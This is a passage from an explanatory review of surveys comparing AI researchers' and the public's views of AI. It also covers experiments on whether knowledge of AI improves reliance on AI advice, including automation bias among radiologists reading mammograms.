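In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report a larger survey. They emailed 99,516 authors of recent AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if they were self-interested. But 43% of them also thought that companies should train AI only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, a rule that would be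 costly for many AI companies. The share among academics was almost the same (47%). Researchers in firms were also more likely than those in universities to name hype as their greatest worry about AI (7% against 4%).

Interests may also help explain why male and female experts disagree, since people who expect AI to serve them less well have a reason to be less enthusiastic about it. Half of the male experts in the American survey thought that the people who design AI take women's experiences and views into account at least somewhat well, but only 27% of the female experts agreed. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 8% of the women named bias as their main worry, compared with 4% of the men. But women may also work in different parts of the field from men, and the American sample was drawn from conferences on AI ethics as well as engineering. The published figures do not separate these possibilities.

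### Similar harms, different benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from polls of the UK public, including one by the Office for National Statistics. The public answered in 2023, a year before the researchers, and most of the researchers worked outside the UK. Small differences between the two groups therefore mean little, although the team found that researchers in the UK answered much like the rest.

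Researchers were far more positive than the public about AI's benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the UK public. 87% of researchers and 57% of the public thought the benefits were at least as great as the risks, while 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks were greater.

The public and the researchers agreed more about harms. When choosing from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The groups therefore share their main worries, but these rankings don't show whether they consider the harms equally serious.

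The researchers also answered an open question about what worried them most. Malicious use came first, at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). About 3% named the danger that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Each person was asked for only one worry, so the other 97% did not necessarily dismiss that danger.

Another survey suggests that many researchers take both risks and benefits seriously. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), whose results O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, questioned 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with the public, and used a statistical method to group people by their patterns of answers.

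| Group | AI scientists (%) | Public (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 40.9 | 21.2 |
| Positive | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Ambiguous | 28.8 | 45.9 |
| Indifferent | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The largest group of scientists was ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. If the sceptics saw high risks and low benefits, as their name suggests, then about 50% of scientists and 47% of the public saw high risks. If the positive group saw low risks and high benefits, then 62% of scientists but only 26% of the public saw high benefits. If so, scientists and the public differed mainly over AI's benefits. This survey and the one by O'Donovan and colleagues each had a response rate of only about 8%, so both may over-represent researchers with a particular interest in AI's social effects.

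### Whether experts discount risk

In the German survey, experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. Brauner and colleagues also concluded that experts give risk less weight than the public does when judging AI's overall value. This would be a difference in values, since two people could agree on AI's risks and benefits and still judge its overall value differently.

The conclusion rests on regressions, which estimate how one rating changes with another while the rest stay the same. Each regression fits a formula to the ratings:

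value = constant + (risk weight × perceived risk) + (benefit weight × perceived benefit)

Brauner and colleagues fitted the formula both across people and across statements. In the first fit, each data point is one participant's average ratings of the statements they saw. In the second, each data point is the average ratings that experts or the public gave to one of the 71 statements.

| | Risk weight: experts | Risk weight: public | Benefit weight: experts | Benefit weight: public |
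|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across people | −0.195 | −0.361 | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Across statements | −0.483 | −0.504 | 0.795 | 0.710 |

Suppose two people see the same benefit in AI, but one rates its risks 20 points higher. The formula predicts that the more worried person will rate AI's value 4 points lower if both are experts, and 7 points lower if both are members of the public. If two uses of AI seem equally beneficial but one seems 20 points riskier, experts and the public will both rate the riskier use about 10 points lower.

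The comparison across statements is closer to what most people would mean by "discounting risk", and it shows that experts marked down risky uses about as heavily as the public did. The comparison across people shows only that experts' general level of worry predicts their overall opinion of AI less well than the public's does. That fits the large ambivalent group that Bao and colleagues found among scientists.

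The difference across people is about 2.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference across statements is only about a third of its standard error. In a further test on the two groups combined, Brauner and colleagues examined whether one group gives higher value ratings than the other at the same levels of risk and benefit. That could be true even if both groups gave risk the same weight, so the test does not show whether they weigh risk differently.

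The formula can also show how much of the gap comes from what people perceive. On a scale where 1 stands for 100 points, the experts' average ratings were 0.193 for risk and 0.153 for benefit. Putting these into the public's formula across statements gives:

0.014 − (0.504 × 0.193) + (0.710 × 0.153) ≈ 0.025

If the public saw the same risks and benefits as the experts, it would therefore be expected to rate AI's value at about +3. The public actually rated it at −20, and the experts at −4. Differences in perceived risk and benefit thus more than account for the gap, and about two-thirds of their effect comes from benefit. At the same levels of perceived risk and benefit, experts rated AI's value slightly lower than the public did.

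This calculation cannot show what caused the ratings. Someone may dislike a use of AI for moral reasons and then rate it as risky and useless, in which case the dislike shaped the ratings that seem to explain it. The public's answers give some reason to suspect this, because people who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). The link was weaker among experts (−0.30). Alhakami and Slovic described a similar pattern in 1994, and Brauner and colleagues suggest that people make their views of risk and benefit consistent to avoid mixed feelings.

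Their method comes from older research on how people judge hazards. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a 1978 paper by Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, helped establish it, and researchers have since used such ratings to study nuclear power, genetically modified food and other technologies. In 2007, Siegrist and colleagues compared 375 laypeople with 46 experts on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. Brauner and colleagues report that the experts saw less risk, and that perceived benefits shaped opinions more than perceived risks did. The same is true of AI. Siegrist and colleagues also found that the gap reflected value judgments as well as differences in knowledge.

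In some other fields, experts see about as much risk as the public does, or more. Health experts tend to rate smoking and obesity as greater risks than the public does, and experts and residents often largely agree about hurricanes in places prone to them. One possible reason for the difference is that experts on nanotechnology and AI often help develop what they are judging, whereas health experts study smoking because of the harm it does.

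### Military and police uses

Averages over many uses of AI can hide strong objections to a few. The most detailed evidence on military uses dates from September and October 2019, about three years before the release of ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers and asked whether they would support or oppose others in their field working on three kinds of military or intelligence project.

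| Project | Strongly opposed (%) | Average answer, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support) |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58 | −1.3 |
| Surveillance tools for intelligence agencies | 20 | −0.3 |
| Military logistics | 6 | +0.5 |

Of the researchers surveyed, 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, an American military project that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the survey, 59% of researchers supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

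Researchers' support for military work therefore depended on what the AI was for. Zhang and colleagues did not ask them for their reasons. The researchers may have thought that autonomous weapons were wrong in principle, that they would make mistakes, or both. The team also did not ask the public the same questions, so the results cannot show that researchers opposed these projects more than other people did.

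The team compared how far each group trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, using a 2018 poll of 2,000 US adults with similar questions. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, rating it 1.74 against the public's 1.06. The researchers were clearly warier of the military, but distrusting an institution that uses AI is separate from doubting whether the AI works.

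In 2024, researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for AI in healthcare or education. This supports the same conclusion, but less strongly, because weak support for funding is milder than opposition to a colleague's work on weapons. Again, there is no comparable public response.

There is less evidence about researchers' views on AI in policing. Researchers in the 2019 survey and the public in the 2018 poll both ranked mass surveillance among the five most important problems for companies and governments to manage. Researchers considered preventing bias in criminal justice slightly more important than the public did, and preventing bias in hiring less important. These answers don't show whether researchers would let the police use a particular tool, such as facial recognition.

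Public opinion of facial recognition depends partly on who expects to suffer from its mistakes. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, surveyed 3,513 UK adults about particular uses of AI. Roshni Modhvadia, one of the researchers, said in the Communications of the ACM article *What Do You Think About AI?* that Black and Asian people were much more concerned than others about facial recognition and policing, and that these tools affect minorities disproportionately. A single figure for the public would hide this difference, as one for experts hides the difference between men and women.

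### Whether mistrust comes from ignorance

According to Modhvadia, a University College London survey found that AI researchers tend to explain the public's low trust in AI by low AI literacy. Social scientists call this the deficit model, because it attributes mistrust to a lack of knowledge. O'Donovan and colleagues, also at the university, argue that scientists and policymakers have often explained mistrust of new technologies this way, and that social research has shown the explanation to be flawed.

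Experts and the public differ in their knowledge and experience of AI. In the American survey, 98% of experts but only a third of the public had used a chatbot. Among those who had, 61% of experts and 33% of the public found chatbots extremely or very helpful. Experts may find them more helpful because they know what to ask, or because more of their work suits a chatbot. In the British survey, 61% of people had heard of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits.

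Whether knowing more about AI makes people more favourable towards it is less clear. Brauner and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that point in different directions. In one, by Novozhilova and colleagues, people who were more familiar with AI trusted it more. In the other, by Lee and colleagues, people who were better educated and knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. If knowledge pushed everyone in the same direction, experts should also agree with one another more than they do. Male and female experts differed by 27 points on whether AI would be good for the United States.

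Researchers also disagree about where AI is heading, despite their greater technical knowledge. About half of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Of those who did not think it inevitable, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did.

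O'Donovan and colleagues go further and suggest that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those further away. Their results show that researchers have many different worries, but this does not mean that individual researchers are uncertain. They also did not compare researchers closer to the technology with those further from it. In the American survey, experts were much less likely than the public to answer "not sure".

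Modhvadia objects to the deficit model on the grounds that people can have well-founded views about AI's effects on society without knowing the technical details. A person applying for welfare benefits does not need to understand machine learning to want a human to hear their appeal. The objection is stronger for the question of whether AI should do a job, which depends partly on what people value and who is harmed by mistakes, than for the question of whether AI does the job better than a person. Someone who has never seen the accident record of driverless taxis is badly placed to judge whether they drive more safely than people do. But that record is knowledge about results, and an AI researcher who works on something else may lack it too.

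Each of these surveys questioned people only once, after the experts had chosen their careers. Learning about AI may have made the experts more favourable towards it, or people who already liked AI may have been more likely to study it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people as they learn about AI, or teach a randomly chosen group about it and compare them with people who were not taught.

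## Experiments on whether knowing about AI improves reliance

Researchers can test whether people who know more about AI use it with better judgment by giving everyone the same AI advice and recording who follows it. Knowledge might calibrate people's reliance, so that they follow fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. It might only make them more or less willing to follow an AI, whether it is right or wrong. Or its effect might depend on the task, making people more willing to use AI for some jobs and more wary of it for others.

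To tell whether knowing about AI improves people's reliance on it or just makes them follow its advice more or less often, an experiment must measure how often they follow correct advice and how often they follow incorrect advice. Much of the research on AI knowledge measures other things, such as willingness to use AI or confidence in the result. The participants have also mostly been students or members of the public, so even the best informed were rarely AI experts like those in the surveys.

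### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, all partly hidden.

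In most rounds, participants then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers said it came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether each suggestion was right, so about half were wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, the suggestions were no more accurate than random guesses, but participants did not know this.

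The researchers scored each person's "AI background" from 0 to 1. Familiarity (how much people had heard or read about AI) and experience (programming and using applications they recognised as AI) each made up 40% of the score. The remaining 20% came from two quiz questions, which only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered fully correctly. A high score therefore mostly reflects exposure to AI, and many high scorers would not count as AI experts.

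Before collecting the data, Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with no background in AI would be suspicious of it, people with a little would think they understood it better than they did, and people with a lot would know its limits. They compared this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability.

The results followed the predicted shape. With other characteristics held at their averages, people with the lowest AI background changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose to 25% as background increased and then fell to 16% at the top of the scale. These rates come from a regression that adds the following amount to the log-odds of changing an answer (a way of writing a probability that lets separate effects add up):

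(1.289 × background) − (1.547 × background²)

At low scores the first term is larger, so reliance rises with background. The squared term grows faster, which slows the rise and stops it at a score of 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547) ≈ 0.42. Beyond that point reliance falls. Starting from 20%, the formula gives these rates:

| AI background | Position in the sample | Answers changed after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
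| 0 | Lowest score | 20% |
| 0.20 | Half of participants scored lower | 23% |
| 0.31 | Three-quarters scored lower | 24% |
| 0.42 | Peak of the curve | 25% |
| 0.86 | Highest score | 19% |
| 1.00 | Nobody scored this high | 16% |

The 16% figure is thus an extrapolation to a score that no participant reached. Within the sample, the curve rises by five percentage points and then falls back to about where it began. At least three-quarters of participants were on the rising part, where more AI background went with slightly more reliance on AI.

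The fall in reliance is less certain than the rise. The squared term is about 2.4 times its standard error, so the curve is unlikely to be due to chance, but reliance that rose and then levelled off could also produce such a curve. The location of the peak is uncertain too. In averages unadjusted for age, country and other characteristics, reliance peaked near the middle of the sample, at a score of about 0.2.

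Skill at the task mattered about as much as AI background. People who identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answer after 18% of the AI's suggestions, compared with just over 25% for people who got them all wrong. That makes sense, because someone who can recognise the aircraft needs advice less.

The curve shows how much people relied on AI, but not whether that reliance was justified. Between the peak and the highest score in the sample, the rate falls by about six changes per 100 rounds, which could mean up to six more correct answers or up to six fewer.

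### Right and wrong advice counted separately

In an appendix to the same paper, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes to people's answers that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, corrections made up about half of these changes at low levels of AI background and nearly 70% at high levels. Someone who guessed at the aircraft and then deferred to the AI at random would score about 50%, so the higher figure suggests that people with more AI background were better at choosing when to defer. But few people had a strong AI background, and the figure leaves out good advice that people refused.

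In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) looked more closely at right and wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets averaged higher on AI background (0.41 against 0.25), and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly.

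The cadets were much less likely than the public to follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Across the rounds with AI advice, whether the AI was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

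Knowledge of AI probably doesn't explain why the cadets did better. In the same analysis, people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice (coefficient 0.069, standard error 0.116). However, the analysis covered only 870 rounds and fitted a straight line, so it could have missed a small effect or a curve like the one in the first experiment.

The original curve does not explain it either. The cadets' average score of 0.41 is close to the curve's peak, so they should have changed their answers slightly more often than the public. But they changed them in 14% of the rounds with advice, from either kind of adviser, compared with 23% for the public. The two papers weight the parts of the score differently, so this comparison is rough.

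There are several other possible explanations. The cadets got 77% of practice aircraft right, compared with 52% for the public, and a single adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage. They had military training and may have taken a military task more seriously. They also took part three years after the public, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the academy's teaching on AI and decision-making helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

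Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected right advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. This comparison is less informative than it appears, because the cadets' figure seems to count rounds with wrong advice in its total. The figure is 229 out of 516 rounds, and 516 is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519). The AI was right in only about half of those, roughly 258, so the cadets apparently "rejected" its right advice about nine times in ten.

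The count seems to include cadets who had already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change their answer when the AI agreed with them, so most of those cases were probably not rejections. The public started with fewer right answers and so needed more corrections. The two groups could therefore have differed in how readily they accepted help when they needed it, even though their figures were similar.

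The cadets did pay more attention to how the adviser was described. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as well tested as when it was described as still being tested. The young people in the public sample changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. In Lee and See's terms, the cadets' reliance had better resolution, although in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

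This is a follow-up rather than an independent replication, because the researchers overlap and the public's data come from the first experiment. It also does not test the curve itself.

### Knowledge and willingness to use AI

Many people expect those who understand AI to be the most eager to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked 301 people online about this in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, and 64% expected it, while 17% expected the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

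The researchers' seven studies mostly found the reverse. One found that, among 27 countries, those with more AI skills were less enthusiastic about AI products, but the pattern may not hold for individuals. The other six tested people's knowledge of AI with 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions and asked them to rate their use of AI or their willingness to use it. The last column of the table shows how much these ratings changed with each additional correct answer on the test, in points on that study's rating scale.

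| Participants | What they were asked | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Whether they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 people online | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 US adults | Whether they preferred AI or a person for five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people online | How interested they were in AI products | −0.04 |
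| 1,099 people online | Whether they preferred AI or a person for 26 tasks | −0.05 |
| 1,006 consumers: tasks that seem to need human qualities | Whether they preferred AI or a person for ten tasks | −0.12 |
| 1,006 consumers: other tasks | Whether they preferred AI or a person for ten tasks | +0.08 |

These effects are modest. Two students whose test scores differed by seven questions would differ by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Literacy explained about 5% of the variation in the students' answers, and between 0.5% and 10% in the next three studies.

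In the study of interest in AI products, people who scored higher on the test were less interested in using AI, even though they thought it was more capable and feared it less. Tully and colleagues attribute this to a weaker sense of wonder. People who knew less were more likely to describe AI as magical, and those who saw it that way were more interested in using it. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, since the researchers did not vary how magical AI seemed.

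Careless answers could produce some of this pattern, because a person who clicks at random will do badly on a test and will also report using tools that many people never use. The researchers screened for inattention in several of the studies. Among the students, 42% failed an attention check, and failing it was weakly correlated with literacy test scores. The result remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded those students.

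The final study, which gives the best clue to what knowing about AI changes, asked one group about tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece for a news outlet. It asked the other about tasks from the same fields that seem to need them less, such as checking facts. People with greater AI literacy were less willing to use AI for the first kind of task and more willing to use it for the second.

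People who knew more about AI therefore varied their preferences more by task. On the seven-point scale, the average preference for AI was 1.17 points higher for tasks like fact-checking than for tasks like opinion writing. That difference grew by 0.19 points for each additional correct answer on the literacy test. It was about 1.7 points (1.17 + 0.19 × 2.94) for people who scored one standard deviation (2.94 questions) above average, and about 0.6 for people who scored one standard deviation below.

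AI experts in the American survey showed a similar pattern. They were much more favourable than the public towards AI driving, but also more likely to say that AI would write songs worse than people do. People who distinguish more sharply between tasks may not do so more accurately. Language models can write fluent opinion pieces but can also invent sources, so someone who trusted them only with fact-checking might be trusting them with the task they do worse. Tully and colleagues did not measure how well AI did any of the tasks, or what people did with its answers.

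### Confidence in results obtained with AI

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 US residents 20 logical-reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and access to ChatGPT running the GPT-4o model. Participants had to send the chatbot at least one message about each question before answering.

On average, participants answered 13.0 questions correctly. The 3,543 people in an earlier study who took the same test without AI averaged 9.5, so the chatbot probably helped a lot. But ChatGPT averaged 13.7 on its own, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. Participants also overestimated their scores, guessing on average that they had answered 16.5 questions correctly.

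Participants then rated their own AI literacy on a three-part questionnaire. The table shows how each part correlated with three outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Self-rated literacy | Overestimating one's score | Actual score | Confidence that separates right answers from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical understanding | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
| Critical appraisal of AI | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
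| Practical use of AI | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Only the correlation of 0.21 is large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. People who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, although this claimed understanding explained only about 4% of the variation. Fernandes and colleagues call it a paradox that people who know more about AI judge their own performance less accurately.

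The questionnaire may have measured self-confidence as well as knowledge. Someone who tends to rate themselves generously could claim both to understand AI and to have scored well on the test, even if knowing about AI had no effect on either claim. The multiple-choice tests that Tully and colleagues used avoid this problem. Because this study had no such test, its result is weak evidence that learning about AI makes people overconfident.

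The last column of the table matters more for reliance, because people have to sense which of an AI's answers are doubtful before they can correct its mistakes. Participants could barely do this. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average confidence was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. People who rated their AI literacy highly were no better at it. Knowing how a language model works may not help much in spotting a flawed argument about a particular logic question.

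Fernandes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 452 people, this time paying them for accurate self-assessment and including a group who worked without AI, and report the same pattern of results. Without AI, the people who did worst on this test overestimated themselves the most (the Dunning–Kruger effect), but in both experiments this effect disappeared when people used AI. This does not contradict Horowitz and Kahn's curve, which applies the Dunning–Kruger idea to knowledge of AI rather than skill at the task.

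How much people overestimate themselves also depends on which AI they use. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and later models reason much better. If an AI got 19 of the 20 questions right and people still guessed that they had scored 16 or 17 with its help, they would be underestimating themselves. Users' overconfidence may not carry over to newer models, but telling good answers from bad ones could become harder as errors get rarer and less obvious.

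### Trust in an AI's explanations

Training in AI may also change what people find convincing. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 people online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. All were 25 or younger, and the two groups had similar levels of education. The researchers tested everyone's knowledge to make sure the groups differed.

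Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and depending on robots to bring them food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made the same moves but explained them differently. The first gave its reasons in plain language. The second only announced its moves, such as going right. The third displayed numerical estimates of how good each possible move was, with no labels to show what the numbers meant or which moves they belonged to.

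The two groups gave similar rankings to the robot that explained its reasons, which came top overall, but differed on the other two. The AI students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were 2.15 times those of people without AI knowledge. The AI students also considered it more intelligent than the robot that announced its moves, whereas the other group saw no clear difference in intelligence among the three. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, and that the AI students were more prone to do so.

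The rankings support a milder version of this conclusion. When asked how confident they were in each robot's ability to do its job, the AI students ranked the robot with the numbers about level with the one that announced its moves. The other group ranked the robot with the numbers clearly lower. On this question, AI training seems to have raised confidence in the numbers only enough to match confidence in the announcements. The AI students had studied this kind of robot and may have guessed what the numbers were, but they could not have learned from this which robot was more capable, since all three behaved identically.

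Participants had to rank the robots without ties, so even those who noticed that the robots were equally good had to place one first. They also never had to decide whether to follow or override a robot. The experiment therefore shows that people with AI training can be swayed by information that means little to others, but not that they would rely on a bad system because of it.

### Whether the results conflict

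The experiments seem to disagree about whether knowledge makes people more careful with AI, largely because they measured different things.

| Experiment | How researchers measured AI knowledge | Outcome | Result for people with more AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Exposure, experience and a short quiz | Reliance on AI advice | More reliance up to a point, then less |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same, weighted differently | Reliance on wrong AI advice | No detectable difference |
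| Tully and colleagues | Multiple-choice tests in most studies | Willingness to use AI | Usually less willing, but more willing for some tasks |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Self-rating | Judgment of one's own score | More overestimation |
| Ehsan and colleagues | AI course and screening test | Opinion of a robot's explanations | A better opinion of unlabelled numbers |

Being less willing to use AI does not make someone better at catching its mistakes. One person could fit every row. An engineer might refuse to let AI write a wedding speech but gladly let it check a spreadsheet, then overrate the result and miss the same errors as everyone else.

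The clearest apparent conflict is that people who knew more about AI were usually less keen on it in the studies by Tully and colleagues, while more background went with more reliance for most people in the first aircraft experiment. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Recognising an aircraft from the shape of its wings does not seem to require empathy, humour or opinions, so it resembles the tasks for which people with higher AI literacy were more willing to use AI. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the researchers measured knowledge differently and nobody gave both kinds of task to the same people.

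The AI's accuracy also affects which habits seem wise. Suppose someone who has learned that AI makes mistakes rejects one in five of its yes-or-no answers at random. In the aircraft experiments, where the AI was right half the time, this would not change the person's accuracy on average. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it would lower the person's accuracy from 95% to (0.8 × 95) + (0.2 × 5) = 77%. Suspicious people can therefore seem well calibrated in an experiment with a poor AI, but could do badly with a good one.

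None of these experiments randomly assigned participants to be taught about AI, so differences in education, interests or self-confidence may explain some of the results. A stronger test would randomly assign the teaching and record how participants responded to right and wrong answers from both a reliable and an unreliable system.

Of the three possible patterns, the experiments best support the one in which the effect of knowledge depends on the task. The main evidence comes from Tully and colleagues, who found that the effect of knowledge on willingness to use AI reversed between two kinds of task. The evidence that knowledge helps people judge when to rely on AI is much weaker. It comes mainly from the first aircraft experiment, in which well-informed people made better-chosen changes, and the follow-up found no link between AI background and resistance to wrong advice. Some results suggest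 that knowledge also brings biases, such as faith in numbers, but none of these experiments linked them to worse decisions. People who understand AI seem more selective about where they would use it, but it is doubtful whether they are better at noticing when it is wrong.

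## Professionals at work with AI, and what they show about automation bias

Radiologists and other professionals can examine the evidence in each case, so they should be better able than students or members of the public to notice when an AI is wrong. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from medicine. Researchers have given doctors advice from real or simulated AI systems, made some of it wrong, and counted how often the doctors followed the wrong advice. Experience usually makes doctors less likely to follow wrong advice, but even very experienced doctors follow a lot of it.

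### Attention and checking

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute automation bias largely to the same loss of attention that produces complacency. A person who is busy with other tasks may stop looking at the evidence that would reveal the automation's mistakes. Skill does not protect them then, because they cannot apply it to evidence they don't look at. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. The studies they reviewed all predate modern AI, so newer experiments are needed to show whether their conclusions still hold.

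Eye-tracking offers a fairly direct test of automation bias. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded where ten readers from England's breast screening programme looked as they examined 60 mammograms (breast X-rays). The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They first worked without AI, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system had missed and 14 cancer-free cases that it had flagged.

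On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also made slightly fewer fixations (pauses of the eye), 0.44 per second instead of 0.47. This fits with reduced attention, but a 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. The readers probably also looked at some suspicious areas and dismissed them because the AI had marked nothing there.

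Part of the fall may reflect a general reluctance to call women back for more tests. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases that the AI wrongly flagged when they used it, and 21% when they didn't. Blind trust in the flags would have lowered the figure with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided, compared with two using AI. The system had placed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35% or less, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. The unaided round always came first, so the readers could also have become less cautious between rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI.

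Radiologists can look at less of an image and still detect cancer more accurately. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes an experiment with mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. According to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography*, radiologists with AI looked directly at a smaller share of the breast (9.5% against 11.1%) but spent longer on the area containing the lesion. Their ability to separate cancers from other cases improved from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI seems to draw attention to the places it marks, which helps if the cancer is in one of them but makes a cancer elsewhere harder to find.

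### Experience and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested how much experience protects radiologists from wrong suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table is calculated by applying the reported rates to those 40 mammograms.

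| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

When the AI was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the correct grade, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. A radiologist who followed all 40 of the AI's suggestions would have given 28 correct grades, or 70%. The inexperienced radiologists did worse than that. The very experienced ones did about as well, because they corrected five or six wrong suggestions but also did not follow about five right ones.

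Some of these errors might have happened without any AI, since the experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones rather than aided reading with unaided reading. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real product. Users might also stop trusting a real product within weeks if it were wrong 30% of the time.

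Experience reduced automation bias in two smaller studies, but by different amounts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. With AI, the number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

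By contrast, in a study led by Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 30% of cases and the least experienced in 42%. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category, so that the errors were plausible. The false aneurysms included normal variations in the shape of blood vessels, which a specialist may have seen many times before. Experience may therefore protect people mainly from mistakes they can learn to recognise. But Pesapane's study had only two radiologists at each level, and the aneurysm study had only a handful, so one unusual reader could have produced much of the difference.

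*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared doctors by specialty rather than seniority. The researchers gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays to diagnose, six with accurate advice and two with inaccurate. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

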